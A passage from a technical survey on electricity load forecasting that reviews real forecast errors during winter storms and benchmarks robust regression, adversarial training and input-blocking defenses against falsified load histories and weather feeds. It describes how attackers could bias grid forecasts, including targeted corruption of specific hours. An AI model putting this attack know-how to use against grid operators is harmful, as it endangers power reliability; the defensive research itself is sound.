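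On January 12, a grid that had committed plants for its forecast plus a 3% reserve, and could take no further action that day, would have run short at the peak. PJM approved 19 real-time pricing cases with a shortage that month, but none of them fell on January 12. This one day is weak evidence that simulations with fixed schedules exaggerate load shedding.

### Texas in February 2021

During extreme cold in February 2021, operators in Texas and neighboring states shed 23,418 MW of load, the largest deliberate power cut in American history. An average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service for more than two days on the grid run by ERCOT, the Texas operator. That was nearly half of the grid's record winter peak demand of 69,871 MW, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a report by FERC and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American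 grid.

Nobody can measure the forecast error on the worst days directly, because that requires estimating how much power disconnected customers would have used. But the forecast was almost certainly not the main cause of the outages. A perfect forecast would have given ERCOT more warning, but the failed plants would still have been offline. Even if the forecast had been 11.6% too low, as one operator's was in a later storm, the error at the record peak would have been about 8,100 MW, less than a quarter of the missing generation.

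### Winter Storm Elliott

Forecasts did worse in December 2022, when Winter Storm Elliott brought severe cold to the eastern United States. Most of the affected operators underestimated demand on December 23 and 24. Power Magazine, quoting a presentation by FERC and NERC, reported that one operator's day-ahead forecast for December 23 was as much as 11.6% too low, and that two other operators' forecasts for December 24 were up to 5% too low. PJM's first forecast of its December 23 peak, made several days ahead, was 14% too low, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*. The largest of these errors are about the size of those in the Swiss experiments.

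At the same time, 90,500 MW of generation failed across the eastern grid, and operators in the Southeast shed 5,400 MW of load, according to a later Power Magazine comparison of winter storms. Some cuts were small and short, such as the 86 MW that Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, shed for 17 minutes (FERC, 2023). PJM, ISO New England and three other operators declared energy emergencies but shed no load, because conditions improved in time.

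The causes are most clearly documented for two Kentucky utilities, LG&E and KU, which ordered rolling blackouts. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) listed unavailable plants, plants that could not reach full output, cuts in imports, and the withdrawal of backup capacity that utilities in the region share. It did not list the utilities' own demand forecast. However, the utilities lost the imports and shared capacity because plants had failed in neighboring regions while demand there was rising. If those neighbors had expected the demand, they might have had more plants ready and more power to spare.

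It is tempting to ask what share of the blackouts the forecasts caused, but the question may have no single answer. For one operator, the sum is roughly

shortfall = forecast error + failed capacity − reserve − extra help on the day

An operator with 700 MW in reserve and no extra help could cover either a forecast that was 500 MW too low or the loss of a 600 MW plant, but if both happened together it would be 400 MW short. During Winter Storm Elliott, plant failures were large enough that they would probably have caused emergencies even with good forecasts, but the forecast errors used up spare capacity that operators badly needed.

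### January 2026, when the forecast was too high

The best-documented recent error was an overestimate. On January 22, 2026, as a storm named Fern approached, PJM forecast that demand would reach a record 147,347 MW on the morning of January 27. Demand that week peaked at 140,049 MW, on January 29. According to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), the effective temperature, which accounts for wind, was 6°F higher on January 27 than forecast on January 22. Temperature forecasts stayed too low all week, even a day ahead.

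School and office closures also lowered demand. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools tend to announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., only hours before the morning peak.

PJM's figures also give a rough estimate of how much a good forecast should change with temperature. PJM attributed about 2 GW of its record forecast to weather 2°F colder than on the day of the previous winter record. That is about 1 GW, or 0.7% of demand, per degree. The day-ahead forecast overestimated the January 27 peak by roughly 10 GW. At 1 GW per degree, a 6°F temperature error would account for about 6 GW of that, and closures and other causes would account for the rest.

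At the same rate, a 4°F error would move PJM's forecast by about 3%, whereas falsifying temperatures by up to 4°F moved the Swiss LSTM's forecasts by at least 7.5% on average. Swiss demand may respond more strongly to cold, and PJM's 2 GW is a rounded figure, but the difference is further evidence that much of the LSTM's response was excessive.

Acting on the overestimate was expensive because PJM had to commit some plants early. Gas for the weekend trades as a package, so PJM had to make its gas commitments by 9 a.m. on Friday, January 23, for a period that lasted until Tuesday morning. The day-ahead market had not yet run for any of those days. PJM also asked the owners of about 90 oil-fired units, totaling roughly 5 GW, to save their fuel for the expected peaks.

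*Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation from PJM's independent market monitor (Romero Luna, 2026), reports $805 million in "uplift" over ten days. Uplift is what plants receive when their market income does not cover their costs. The overestimate of demand can explain only part of this sum. PJM also committed plants early because it doubted that they could get gas or start in severe cold, and Romero Luna blamed the problem on vague rules about what plants must be able to do. Day-ahead prices averaged $362 per MWh and real-time prices $290. An overestimate of demand would be expected to produce such a gap, but swings in the gas price could have had the same effect.

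PJM's forecast was too high, which was fortunate for reliability. Although outages averaged 24,273 MW from January 23 to 31, PJM had enough generation to cover its reserves and exports, and it sold up to 3,000 MW of emergency power to MISO, its Midwestern neighbor. The same outages would have been much harder to manage if the forecast had been 10 GW too low.

In Texas, ERCOT overestimated demand during the same storm. ERCOT (2026) had forecast a potential peak of about 84,500 MW, assuming that no customers cut back. Demand on January 26 and 27 was lower than expected, and ERCOT later estimated that several types of large customers had reduced their use. Some of the apparent error may therefore have come from customers reacting to the storm and to warnings about it. Such reactions make the effect of a biased forecast harder to measure, because customers who respond to a forecast can make it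 wrong.

FERC reported no significant disruptions to the electric system nationwide during the storms of early 2026, but it listed better load forecasting among the improvements operators need to make.

### California's manual adjustments

Grid operators in California deliberately bias some of their demand forecasts upward by hand, to correct for known weaknesses in the market's model and to have more flexible capacity running before demand climbs in the evening. The California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) includes hourly averages of these adjustments.

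| Time of day and market run | Largest average addition in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Morning, hour-ahead | About 770 MW |
| Evening, hour-ahead | About 1,400 MW |
| Evening, five-minute | About 430 MW |

The evening adjustment in the hour-ahead run was about 400 MW lower than in the two previous years. It is still about 6% of the grid's average demand, which I estimate at roughly 23,000 MW from the report's cost figures. The adjustment is larger in the hour-ahead run because operators can still schedule more plants and imports at that stage. Much of it is gone by the five-minute run, which sets each plant's final output.

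An attacker who lowered the evening forecast by 6% would roughly cancel this addition, leaving the operator no margin for ordinary errors. But operators revise the adjustment during the day, so they could respond to an attack by adding more.

California's market monitor found that operators' forecast adjustments help make prices higher in the 15-minute market than in the five-minute market. Hildebrandt (2024), who heads the monitor, accepted that a large enough increase in the day-ahead forecast is critical when capacity is tight, because it stops the market from promising too much power to other regions, but warned that large increases raise costs. Morales and colleagues proposed replacing operators' experience with a program that learns from past data which adjustment leads to the lowest total cost.

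Some of the largest adjustments of 2025 came on March 14 and 15, when operators at times added 2,500 MW or more to the forecast between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. The monitor linked these adjustments to unusually low solar output and to plants that departed from their schedules, possibly because of the weather. The solar forecast error itself could have been larger or smaller than 2,500 MW. An adjustment of that size is about 11% of average demand, so operators can evidently make a very large correction on the day itself.

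### How operators absorb an error during the day

A forecast error costs an operator least to correct before the operator has acted on the forecast. California's residual unit commitment process commits extra plants after the day-ahead market, and in 2025 these plants had a combined minimum output averaging 280 MW. About 5% of that, or 14 MW, came from plants that need a binding instruction a day ahead. The rest came from plants that start quickly, so the operator could wait until the next day to decide whether it needed them.

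A falsely high forecast would therefore do little harm in California on a typical day if operators noticed it by morning. A very large error might exhaust the quick plants and force the operator to use slower ones, which can take 5 to 18 hours to start. PJM had no such flexibility with its weekend gas commitments in January 2026. The harm from an overestimate depends heavily on how far ahead the operator has to make commitments.

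When forecasts underestimate demand, imports and stored energy matter more. In the cold weather of January 2025, PJM exported 7,650 MW during peak demand, and batteries in Texas supplied 3,800 MW at peak times, according to Utility Dive. Operators shed no load that month, even though unplanned outages peaked at 71,022 MW across the eastern and Texas grids. Demand forecasts were also more accurate than in earlier storms, so the outages did not coincide with errors as large as those in Elliott. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reported that transfers between regions were again key to avoiding blackouts in early 2026.

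Imports from neighboring systems were not always available during Winter Storm Elliott. Kentucky lost its imports when its neighbors ran short of power, and PJM cut a transfer to the Tennessee Valley Authority to relieve an overloaded part of the network. A false weather forecast that misled several operators at once could limit imports in a similar way.

### How far storms resemble attacks

Natural errors may overstate or understate the harm an attack could do. Nobody chose the errors during Elliott to do harm, and PJM's largest error in January 2026 happened to be on the safer side. An attacker could choose the direction and timing of an error.

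However, storms cause plant failures as well as forecast errors, and an attacker who can only falsify weather data has no control over plants. Elliott is therefore a poor guide to an attack on an ordinary day, when many more plants would be able to start. An attacker could wait for a forecast storm, but operators prepare for storms too. Before Fern, PJM recalled plants from maintenance and committed extra capacity, and ERCOT now keeps more backup power ready than it did in 2021, according to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

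The choice of cases also creates a bias. Regulators investigate storms in which customers lost power or nearly did, while a 4% error on a quiet day gets one line in a monthly report. Anyone who studied only these inquiries would overestimate how often large errors lead to blackouts.

None of these errors, or of the incidents that research papers cite, is a confirmed case of an attacker biasing a grid operator's forecast. The 2018 attack on a forecasting supplier apparently caused a service outage, and the British wind farms that overstated their output did so in their own forecasts.

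The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. A false weather feed that shifted one day's forecast by 2% would be hard to distinguish from a normal error. Even a large shift could look like an ordinary weather error. PJM's explanation for January 27, "much warmer than forecast," would also fit a day when someone had falsified the forecast temperatures. Investigators could compare the operator's feed with other weather services' forecasts for the same day, since a genuine 6°F error would probably appear in several of them.

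## Benchmarks of classical and robust regression on corrupted load data

These benchmarks test attacks that falsify the records of past electricity use while the weather data stay accurate. They therefore measure resistance to bad training data, and a model that does well in them may still forecast badly if tomorrow's weather feed contains a false temperature. PJM's overestimate of demand on January 27, 2026 was a different kind of problem, because PJM still had correct records of its customers' electricity use and could fit later models to them.

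### The standard linear model

Most of these studies use the same model, known as "Tao's vanilla benchmark" after the forecaster Tao Hong. It was the baseline in the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012, which also supplied most of the data: several years of hourly loads from 20 zones, with readings from 11 weather stations. For each hour, the model predicts

load = β₀ + β₁ · trend + month + (weekday × hour) + f(T)

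f(T) = a·T + b·T² + c·T³

T is the temperature in that hour. The month term adds one of 12 amounts, and the weekday × hour term adds one of 168 amounts, one for each hour of the week. The squares and cubes of T let the forecast rise in both cold and hot weather, as demand does. The coefficients a, b and c vary with the hour and the month, so a degree of warming can affect the forecast differently on a July afternoon than on a January night. The model is linear because its forecast is a weighted sum of its 289 variables.

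The model does not use recent demand as an input, so a false meter reading can affect it only by entering the historical data used to refit it. The omission also reduces accuracy. On clean data, the model's MAPE is about 5%, compared with 1% to 2% for PJM's day-ahead forecasts.

### Four models and a corrupted history

Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, compared four models for forecasting load from corrupted data: a neural network and three kinds of regression. Linear regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the total squared error. Support vector regression ignores errors inside a narrow band and penalizes larger ones linearly. Fuzzy interaction regression gives each coefficient a range instead of a single value, and typically looks for the narrowest ranges that still cover the observed loads.

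Luo and colleagues multiplied historical loads by random factors, fitted four models to the corrupted data and forecast the next year. Support vector regression was the most robust, with linear regression close behind. Fuzzy regression was the least robust, perhaps because a single extreme load can widen its ranges. All four models failed when the corruption was large.

In *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) fitted models to the competition's total load for 2005 and 2006 and tested them on 2007. When they raised 40% of the loads by an average of 25%, the linear model's MAPE climbed from 5.2% to 9.2%. It reached 17.4% when the average increase was 50%, and 27.5% when it was 75%.

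Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces these figures. If 40% of the loads are 50% too high, the recorded load in any given conditions is 20% too high on average. Least squares fits averages, so the forecasts should also be about 20% too high. The same reasoning gives 10% and 30% for the other two cases. The measured errors are slightly smaller, probably because the model's clean forecasts for 2007 were about 2% too low. That would also explain why the error fell from 5.22% to 5.09% under a very mild attack that changed every load, by an average of +2.5%.

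### Five loads, one of them false

Robust regression limits the influence of suspicious data. Suppose a forecaster has five past loads for similar hours, in megawatts, and the last is false:

100, 102, 98, 101, 61

The mean is 92.4, well below every true load. The median, the middle value when the loads are in order, is 100.

The two differ because the mean minimizes the sum of squared errors, while the median minimizes the sum of absolute errors. Each load therefore pulls on the mean in proportion to its distance from it. At the mean of 92.4, the false load of 61 pulls down by 31.4 and the four true loads together pull up by the same amount. Every load pulls on the median equally hard, however far away it is, so a false load of 10 would shift it no more than one of 61.

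The median works only while most of the data are true. If the attacker also changes 100 to 60 and 98 to 59, the sorted loads are 59, 60, 61, 101 and 102, and the median is 61. An estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of false data it can tolerate before its error may become large. For the median, it is one half.

Absolute-error regression, or L1 regression, extends the median to a full model. It chooses the coefficients w to

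minimize Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ·w|

where yᵢ is a recorded load and xᵢ contains the temperature and calendar variables for that hour. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so no simple formula gives the answer. A forecaster can instead split each error into a part above the fit, uᵢ, and a part below it, vᵢ, which turns the task into a linear program:

minimize Σ (uᵢ + vᵢ)

subject to yᵢ − xᵢ·w = uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ and vᵢ at least zero

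Luo, Hong and Fang (2019), in *Robust regression models for load forecasting*, fitted the standard load model with L1 regression and with two versions of reweighted least squares. All three methods were more robust than the four models from 2018, and L1 regression did best.

### Reweighting and trimming

Reweighted least squares starts with an ordinary fit and then gives less weight to the loads that fit badly. Jiao, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, set out the classic version, due to the statistician Peter Huber. After each fit, the forecaster takes the errors rᵢ and estimates their normal spread:

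s = median of |rᵢ| / 0.6745

The scaled error is eᵢ = rᵢ / s, and each load gets the weight

1 if |eᵢ| ≤ 1.345, and 1.345 / |eᵢ| otherwise

The forecaster refits the model with these weights and repeats until the coefficients stop changing. If the errors are normally distributed, the constant 0.6745 makes s match their standard deviation, and 1.345 keeps the method 95% as efficient as least squares on clean data.

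With the five loads, the first fit is the mean, 92.4. The errors are 7.6, 9.6, 5.6, 8.6 and −31.4, so s is 8.6 / 0.6745, or about 12.7. The false load is 2.46s from the mean and gets a weight of 0.55, which moves the estimate to 95.5. The new errors give a smaller s, so the false load is further away relative to s and loses more weight. The estimate converges to 99.5.

A stricter rule, the bisquare, lowers the weight smoothly and reaches zero at 4.685 units:

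(1 − (eᵢ / 4.685)²)² if |eᵢ| < 4.685, and 0 otherwise

It ends up ignoring the false load entirely and gives about 100.3.

Both rules rely on s, which false data can inflate. Jiao and colleagues therefore replaced Huber's fixed threshold with a percentile, so that the method always reduces the weight of, say, the worst-fitting 30% of loads. On the competition data, this gave much lower errors than the classic method when a large share of the loads was false or the changes were large. The advantage was less clear when the attacker lowered the loads. The forecaster also has to choose the percentage without knowing how much of the history is false.

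Trimming discards suspicious loads altogether. In its basic form, the forecaster chooses coefficients to

minimize r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎

where the squared errors run from smallest to largest and only the first h count. If the forecaster expects one false load among the five, h is 4 and the estimate is 100.25. Expecting two would make h equal to 3, which also throws out the genuine 98 and gives 101. Expecting none would bring back the mean.

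Adaptive trimming methods use the data to estimate how many observations to discard. The method in *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression* (Jiao, Tang and colleagues, 2022) trims a share of the data equal to its estimate of the share that is false, and it outperformed standard robust regression in various settings. VandenHeuvel, Wu and Wang (2023) developed another adaptive trimming method in *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks*. They found that methods generally performed much better when their settings were estimated from the data than when they were fixed.

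### Beyond 40%

Luo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that none of their earlier robust models could forecast accurately under large attacks, especially once more than 40% of the data was false. Their new model combines L1 regression with support vector regression. It first makes an L1 fit and calculates the size of each error, gᵢ. Each load then gets the weight

exp( −|gᵢ − g| / m )

where g is the median of the gᵢ and m is the median of |gᵢ − g|. A support vector model then fits a curved surface to the weighted loads.

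In the five-load example, the L1 fit is 100, the errors are 0, 2, 2, 1 and 39, and the false load's weight is almost zero. As an odd side effect, the rule gives the highest weight to loads with a typical error, so 102 and 98 each get a weight of 1, while the load of 100, which fits perfectly, gets only 0.14. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some genuine loads may receive little weight.

The table gives the MAPE of five methods after the attacker raised a random share of the loads by an average of 50%, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points.

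| Share falsified | Least squares | Support vector | Bisquare | L1 | Weighted support vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 40% | 17.4% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 22.7% | 8.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 27.4% | 12.9% | 21.9% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 32.5% | 19.8% | 29.2% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 37.2% | 28.7% | 35.3% | 31.2% | 19.3% |
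| 90% | 42.0% | 37.3% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 32.1% |

On clean data, the robust methods L1 regression and bisquare add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the error. At 40% corruption, they remove all the error that the corruption causes.

A regression method can still work when 60% of the data is false because the false loads differ from one another. They are spread widely enough that about one in six is too low and some others are nearly right. L1 regression follows the median of the true and false loads combined. When 70% of the loads are false, that median is about 22% above the true load, close to the measured error of 20.6%.

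Less varied false data are much harder to resist. With 70% of the loads false and the average increase still 50%, halving the spread of the increases to 25 percentage points raised the weighted method's error from 9.6% to 28.3%. If an attacker changed every chosen load by the same percentage, the method would have even less variation by which to identify the false data.

The bisquare method can fail with only 40% of the data false if the false loads are consistent with one another. When Luo and colleagues cut 40% of the loads by exactly 60%, its error was 23.9%, hardly better than the 24.6% for least squares. Suppose the true loads are all 100 and the false ones are all 40. The first fit is 76, which is 24 below the true loads and 36 above the false ones. The median absolute error is 24, so s is about 36, and a false load is only about one s from the fit. Its weight is therefore 0.91, compared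 with 0.96 for a true load. Refitting barely changes the estimate, which settles at about 77.

In the same test, L1 regression's error was only 8.2%, compared with 6.6% when the cuts were just 10%. This small increase is expected because L1 regression estimates a median. If two of five loads are false and low, the median is the lowest of the three true ones, no matter how low the false ones are. The weighted support vector method had the lowest error, at 6.2%.

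Luo and colleagues found a similar ranking on data from New England. When they falsified 70% of the history, mostly downward, the error for the whole region was 4.9% with the weighted method, 9.4% with L1 regression and 19.1% with least squares. On the competition's separate zones, L1 regression beat the weighted method in a few cases. The weighted method also needs more tuning. Luo and colleagues used one of two settings for the width of the band in which it ignores errors, but did not explain how to choose between them.

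### How realistic is the corruption?

Two years of hourly history contain 17,520 loads, so falsifying 40% means changing about 7,000 of them. Random changes of 50% would make recorded demand jump up and down from hour to hour, and simple checks should catch many of these changes before anyone fits a model. Yue, Hong and Wang (2019) set out to improve this kind of check in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*.

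An operator would also notice that a model trained on such a history forecast 17% too high day after day, because true demand would expose the error unless the attacker falsified the new readings too. A false weather feed, by contrast, can cause damage in a single day. The high corruption levels in these benchmarks are useful for ranking methods, but they are a poor guide to an operator's losses.

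Small, consistent changes are more plausible and harder to filter out. When Luo and colleagues changed all the loads by an average of +15%, with a spread of 30 points, every method had an error between 11% and 13%. Robust regression relies on most of the data being clean, and in this test none of it was. Luo and colleagues suggest combining robust regression with methods that detect attacks.

Tests with random corruption also fail to reveal a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The standard model has a separate term for each hour of the week, and a two-year history contains only about 104 Mondays at 6 p.m. An attacker who lowered 60 of those loads by 20% would change just 0.3% of the data, but more than half of the loads for that hour. L1 regression would then lower the forecast for every Monday at 6 p.m., probably by most of the 20%. The breakdown point for the whole history gives no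 protection against this. Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, studied deliberately designed corruption of both linear and neural models, and Luo and colleagues list attacks on peak periods among the cases that still need study.

### A 2025 method that corrects suspicious loads

If the first fit is poor, robust methods that discard outliers can mistake true loads for outliers and discard them, which makes the next fit worse. Statisticians call this swamping. Song and Wang designed their 2025 outlier-detection model to avoid it by correcting suspicious loads instead of removing them.

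The model treats each recorded load as a prediction plus ordinary noise plus a possible falsification zᵢ. It estimates the coefficients w and the falsifications together:

minimize ½ Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·w − zᵢ)² + δ Σ | zᵢ / (yᵢ − xᵢ·w) |

The first sum favors a close fit after the model removes the falsifications. The second penalizes treating many loads as false. When a load is far from the fit, nearly all of its error is falsification and the ratio is close to 1, so the penalty roughly counts the false loads. A load that is off by 40 MW therefore adds little more to the penalty than one that is off by 20 MW.

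The procedure alternates between the two unknowns. With the current coefficients, each load has an error rᵢ, and the best estimate of its falsification is

zᵢ = 0 if |rᵢ| ≤ √δ, and rᵢ − δ / rᵢ otherwise

In their simulations, Song and Wang set δ to six times the square of the normal spread. If the fit is 100 MW and the spread is 2 MW, δ is 24 and the model leaves errors below 4.9 MW alone. It corrects the false load of 61 MW to 99.4 MW, but moves a recorded load of 106 MW, which may be genuine, only to 104 MW. The model then updates its coefficients using the corrected loads, and a genuine load that looked suspicious at first can later recover its full influence.

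Song and Wang tested the method against other robust methods on artificial data, where it usually tolerated the largest share of false values. Every method tolerated a smaller share as the number of variables grew, which is a problem for a load model with hundreds of them. They therefore fit the model in two stages. The variables in a load model overlap heavily, so a smaller set of combinations of them captures most of their variation. The first stage uses only those combinations to find a sound starting point, and the second uses all the variables. The method is also much faster than L1 regression on large datasets.

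They then fitted the standard load model to New England data from 2013 and 2014 and forecast 2015. On clean data, the average MAPE over ten series was 4.10%, about the same as with least squares. They also falsified up to 80% of the history, in both directions, and reported substantially better forecasts. But the paper shows those results only in graphs, and it is an unfinished draft with placeholder text for a conclusion. The evidence for the method's advantage on real loads is therefore weaker than the evidence for L1 regression.

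### Are simple models safer than neural ones?

When the load history is corrupted, the fitting rule seems to matter more than the model's simplicity. In the 2022 tests, least squares and L1 regression used the same variables, but with 40% of the loads falsified, their errors were 17.4% and 5.2%, respectively. A neural network that minimizes squared error also learns averages, so it should be about as vulnerable to this kind of corruption as least squares. Training it on absolute errors would make it learn medians instead, which should give it much of L1 regression's protection, although a very flexible network might still memorize individual false loads.

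The published rankings do not settle which forecasting methods are most robust. In the 2018 benchmark, the neural network did worse than linear regression but better than fuzzy regression. *Robustness of short term wind power forecasting against false data* compared six wind forecasters and also found a support vector method the most robust of those that predict a single value. None of the six was accurate under a very strong attack. By contrast, Moradzadeh, Mohammadpourfard and colleagues (2022), in *Electric load forecasting under False Data Injection Attacks using deep learning*, built a deep network for the distribution grid of Tabriz, Iran, that was more accurate than the other methods they tried, both with ordinary noise and with falsified data. They designed the network to cope with bad data, so its success doesn't show that neural forecasters in general are robust.

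When an attacker falsifies live data rather than training data, the choice of inputs matters most. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, used data from the same 2012 competition, but trained their neural network on clean loads and falsified the live ones. The network predicted the next day's average load from the past 168 hourly loads, with a MAPE of 7.6% on clean data. Some attacks caused severe errors, and changes to the most recent hours did far more harm than changes to earlier ones. The standard linear model takes no recent loads, so this attack would not have affected it or a neural network with the same inputs.

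The standard linear model is less vulnerable to false temperatures than the Swiss neural networks that Chen and colleagues attacked. It uses only one temperature for each hour, so an attacker cannot raise some readings and lower others to push a single forecast further. A linear model with many temperature inputs can lose this advantage, as the forecaster with weights of 40, −25 and 30 did.

Robust regression does not protect against a false temperature input, because even a perfectly fitted model will forecast the load appropriate to that temperature. A corrupted load history can make the resulting error larger. If random falsification of the history raises all of a least-squares model's forecasts by 20%, it also makes the temperature slope 20% steeper, so each false degree changes the forecast by more.

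None of these benchmarks tests the same load models against both a corrupted history and false live temperatures. Luo and colleagues say that attacks on temperature data still need investigation. The 2012 competition data contain both loads and temperatures, so a researcher could fit a linear model and a neural network with identical inputs, each once with squared errors and once with absolute errors. The researcher could test resistance to a corrupted history by falsifying 5% of it, and resistance to false live temperatures by changing them by up to 4°F and comparing the result with that of a uniform 4°F shift.

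## Tests of adversarial training and guaranteed error bounds

Researchers have tried two defenses against false live inputs, such as a wrong temperature in tomorrow's weather feed, where robust regression does not help. Adversarial training refits the forecasting model so that such inputs change its forecasts less, and a certified bound is a proven limit on how much they can change those forecasts.

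### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the ordinary problem of fitting the parameters θ to past data:

minimize over θ: Σ [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of ( y − f_θ(x + δ) )² ]

The inner step looks for the perturbation δ that makes each past forecast as wrong as possible, usually with the same small gradient steps that attackers use. The outer step holds that perturbation fixed and adjusts θ to reduce the error. The two steps alternate because the worst perturbation may change when θ changes.

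Finding the worst attack on a linear forecaster requires no search, because that attack always increases the absolute error by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore amounts to penalizing large weights. The three-station forecaster, for example, has weights of 40, −25 and 30 MW per degree. Suppose the stations are always either all 10 degrees above normal or all 10 degrees below, other influences raise or lower demand by 100 MW, and the attacker can change each temperature by up to 4 degrees.

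| Weights (MW per degree) | RMSE, clean | RMSE, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 40, −25, 30 | 100 MW | 480 MW |
| 15, 15, 15 | 100 MW | 280 MW |
| 11.8, 11.8, 11.8 | 139 MW | 260 MW |

Adversarial training would choose the last row. Moving from the first row to the second removes the excess response without raising the everyday error. Moving from the second to the third weakens the justified response, which raises the everyday error by 39% and reduces the error under attack by 7%. This may be why retraining helped the national wind model of Heinrich and colleagues a lot but their wind farm models only a little.

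Adversarial training also takes longer. Each step of the inner search requires about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search makes training take roughly eleven times as long.

### Attacks that the training left out

Adversarial training exposes a model only to the perturbations that its search found during training. The model may still be vulnerable to larger changes, to changes in other inputs, or to perturbations that a better search would find.

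In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial training on a network that forecasts ten electricity series together. The attacker tries to spoil the forecast for one series by altering only the histories of the others. During adversarial training, the altered histories come from a learned random attack that changes a few series at a time. They compared this method with training on randomly noisy data, both alone and combined with random smoothing, which averages the forecasts from many noisy copies of the input. The table shows the loss under the stronger of their two attacks. The loss is a score for probabilistic forecasts, and lower is better.

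| Series the attacker may alter | No defense | Noisy training | Noisy training and smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

With one series altered, all three defenses made the forecast worse than no defense. Adversarial training seems to do very well when the attacker can alter five series, but its loss with three altered was 0.808. An attacker allowed five series could alter only three, so the worst-case loss for five is at least 0.808, and the attack in this test must have failed to find it. The comparison is also noisy, since the adversarially trained model's loss without an attack was 0.234 in this test and 0.215 in a companion test. Liu and colleagues also used traffic, taxi and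 web datasets, which are not energy data.

### Blocking a demand forecaster's inputs

Blocking data may be easier for an attacker than replacing them with convincing false values. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, studied this kind of attack on a neural network that forecasts one city's hourly demand. The network has 12 inputs. Six are weather values (pressure, cloud cover, humidity, temperature, wind direction and wind speed), and the attacker can block any of them. The other six encode the date and time, which the operator already knows. The network has three hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 units, a single output and about 1,560 parameters.

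When a value is missing, the operator has to put something in its place. If x is the true value and c the replacement, the network receives

m·x + (1 − m)·c

where the attacker sets m to 0 to block the input and 1 to leave it alone. The attacker may block at most β inputs and looks for the choice that gives the highest or lowest forecast.

Xu and Teng find the exact answer by rewriting the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This is possible because each hidden unit does something very simple. It takes a weighted sum a of its inputs and outputs z, which equals a if a is positive and zero otherwise. If a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities and one yes-or-no variable v describe the unit completely:

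z ≥ a, z ≥ 0

z ≤ u·v, z ≤ a − l·(1 − v)

If v is 1, the inequalities force z to equal a, and if v is 0, they force z to be 0. A solver can then search all the units' on-off patterns together and prove it has found the worst one. The proof holds only if every value a can take lies between l and u.

The blocking attack does not require this exact search, because six inputs that are each either blocked or not give only 64 combinations, and a computer could run a network this small on all of them almost instantly. The search is more useful for altered inputs, which can take any value within the limit, or for models with many more inputs to block.

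Blocking more inputs did more damage, but blocking more than three added little. When the attacker tried to lower the forecast and the operator filled gaps with averages, the most damaging choice usually blocked three inputs, even if all six were allowed. For a small share of hours, no choice could lower the forecast at all. Filling gaps with zeros let the attacker do more harm than filling them with averages. This is unsurprising because Xu and Teng had scaled the weather data from 0 to 1, so replacing a missing temperature with zero gave the model the coldest temperature in the data. Much of the resulting error would be the model's reasonable response to a very poor replacement value.

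Blocking up to six inputs raised the forecast about as much as altering every weather value by a tenth of its range, though larger alterations raised it more. Blocking also lowered the forecast more than any of the alterations tested.

The retraining loss gave equal weight to three errors: the ordinary error, the error when blocking raises the forecast as far as possible, and the error when it lowers the forecast as far as possible. Including the ordinary error keeps the model from losing too much accuracy on clean data. Solving the programs one at a time took about 50 milliseconds per hour of data, or half an hour for each pass through the 32,000 hours. Running them in parallel cut each pass to 1.7 minutes, so 150 passes would take a little over four hours.

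| Training | MAPE on clean test data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07% |
| Against blocking, gaps filled with averages | 6.88% |
| Against blocking, gaps filled with zeros | 6.95% |

Retraining generally cut the attack's effect by more than half. Some protection also carried over to a different attack, since the model trained on zeros resisted the attack with averages better than the model trained for that attack did. But retraining also made the forecast error 13% to 15% larger on days without an attack.

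The halving refers to how far the attack moves the forecast, not to the final error. Xu and Teng also split the hours at random between training and testing, and kept the version of the model that did best on the test data, so the reported errors without an attack are probably somewhat too low. They tested the retrained models only against blocking, so it is unknown whether those models resist altered weather data.

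### Wind forecasts with missing measurements

Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025) address the same problem for wind power in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*. Because repeatedly solving mixed-integer programs during training may take too much computation, they use a faster search that removes one input at a time, always choosing the one whose removal does the most harm.

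The data cover 2018 at 15-minute intervals and come from eight neighboring wind plants in northern New York with a total capacity of 1,127 MW. The forecaster predicts the output of one 100 MW plant from a weather-based forecast and 24 measurements, the last three from each of the eight plants. Any of the measurements can go missing, but the weather-based forecast is always available.

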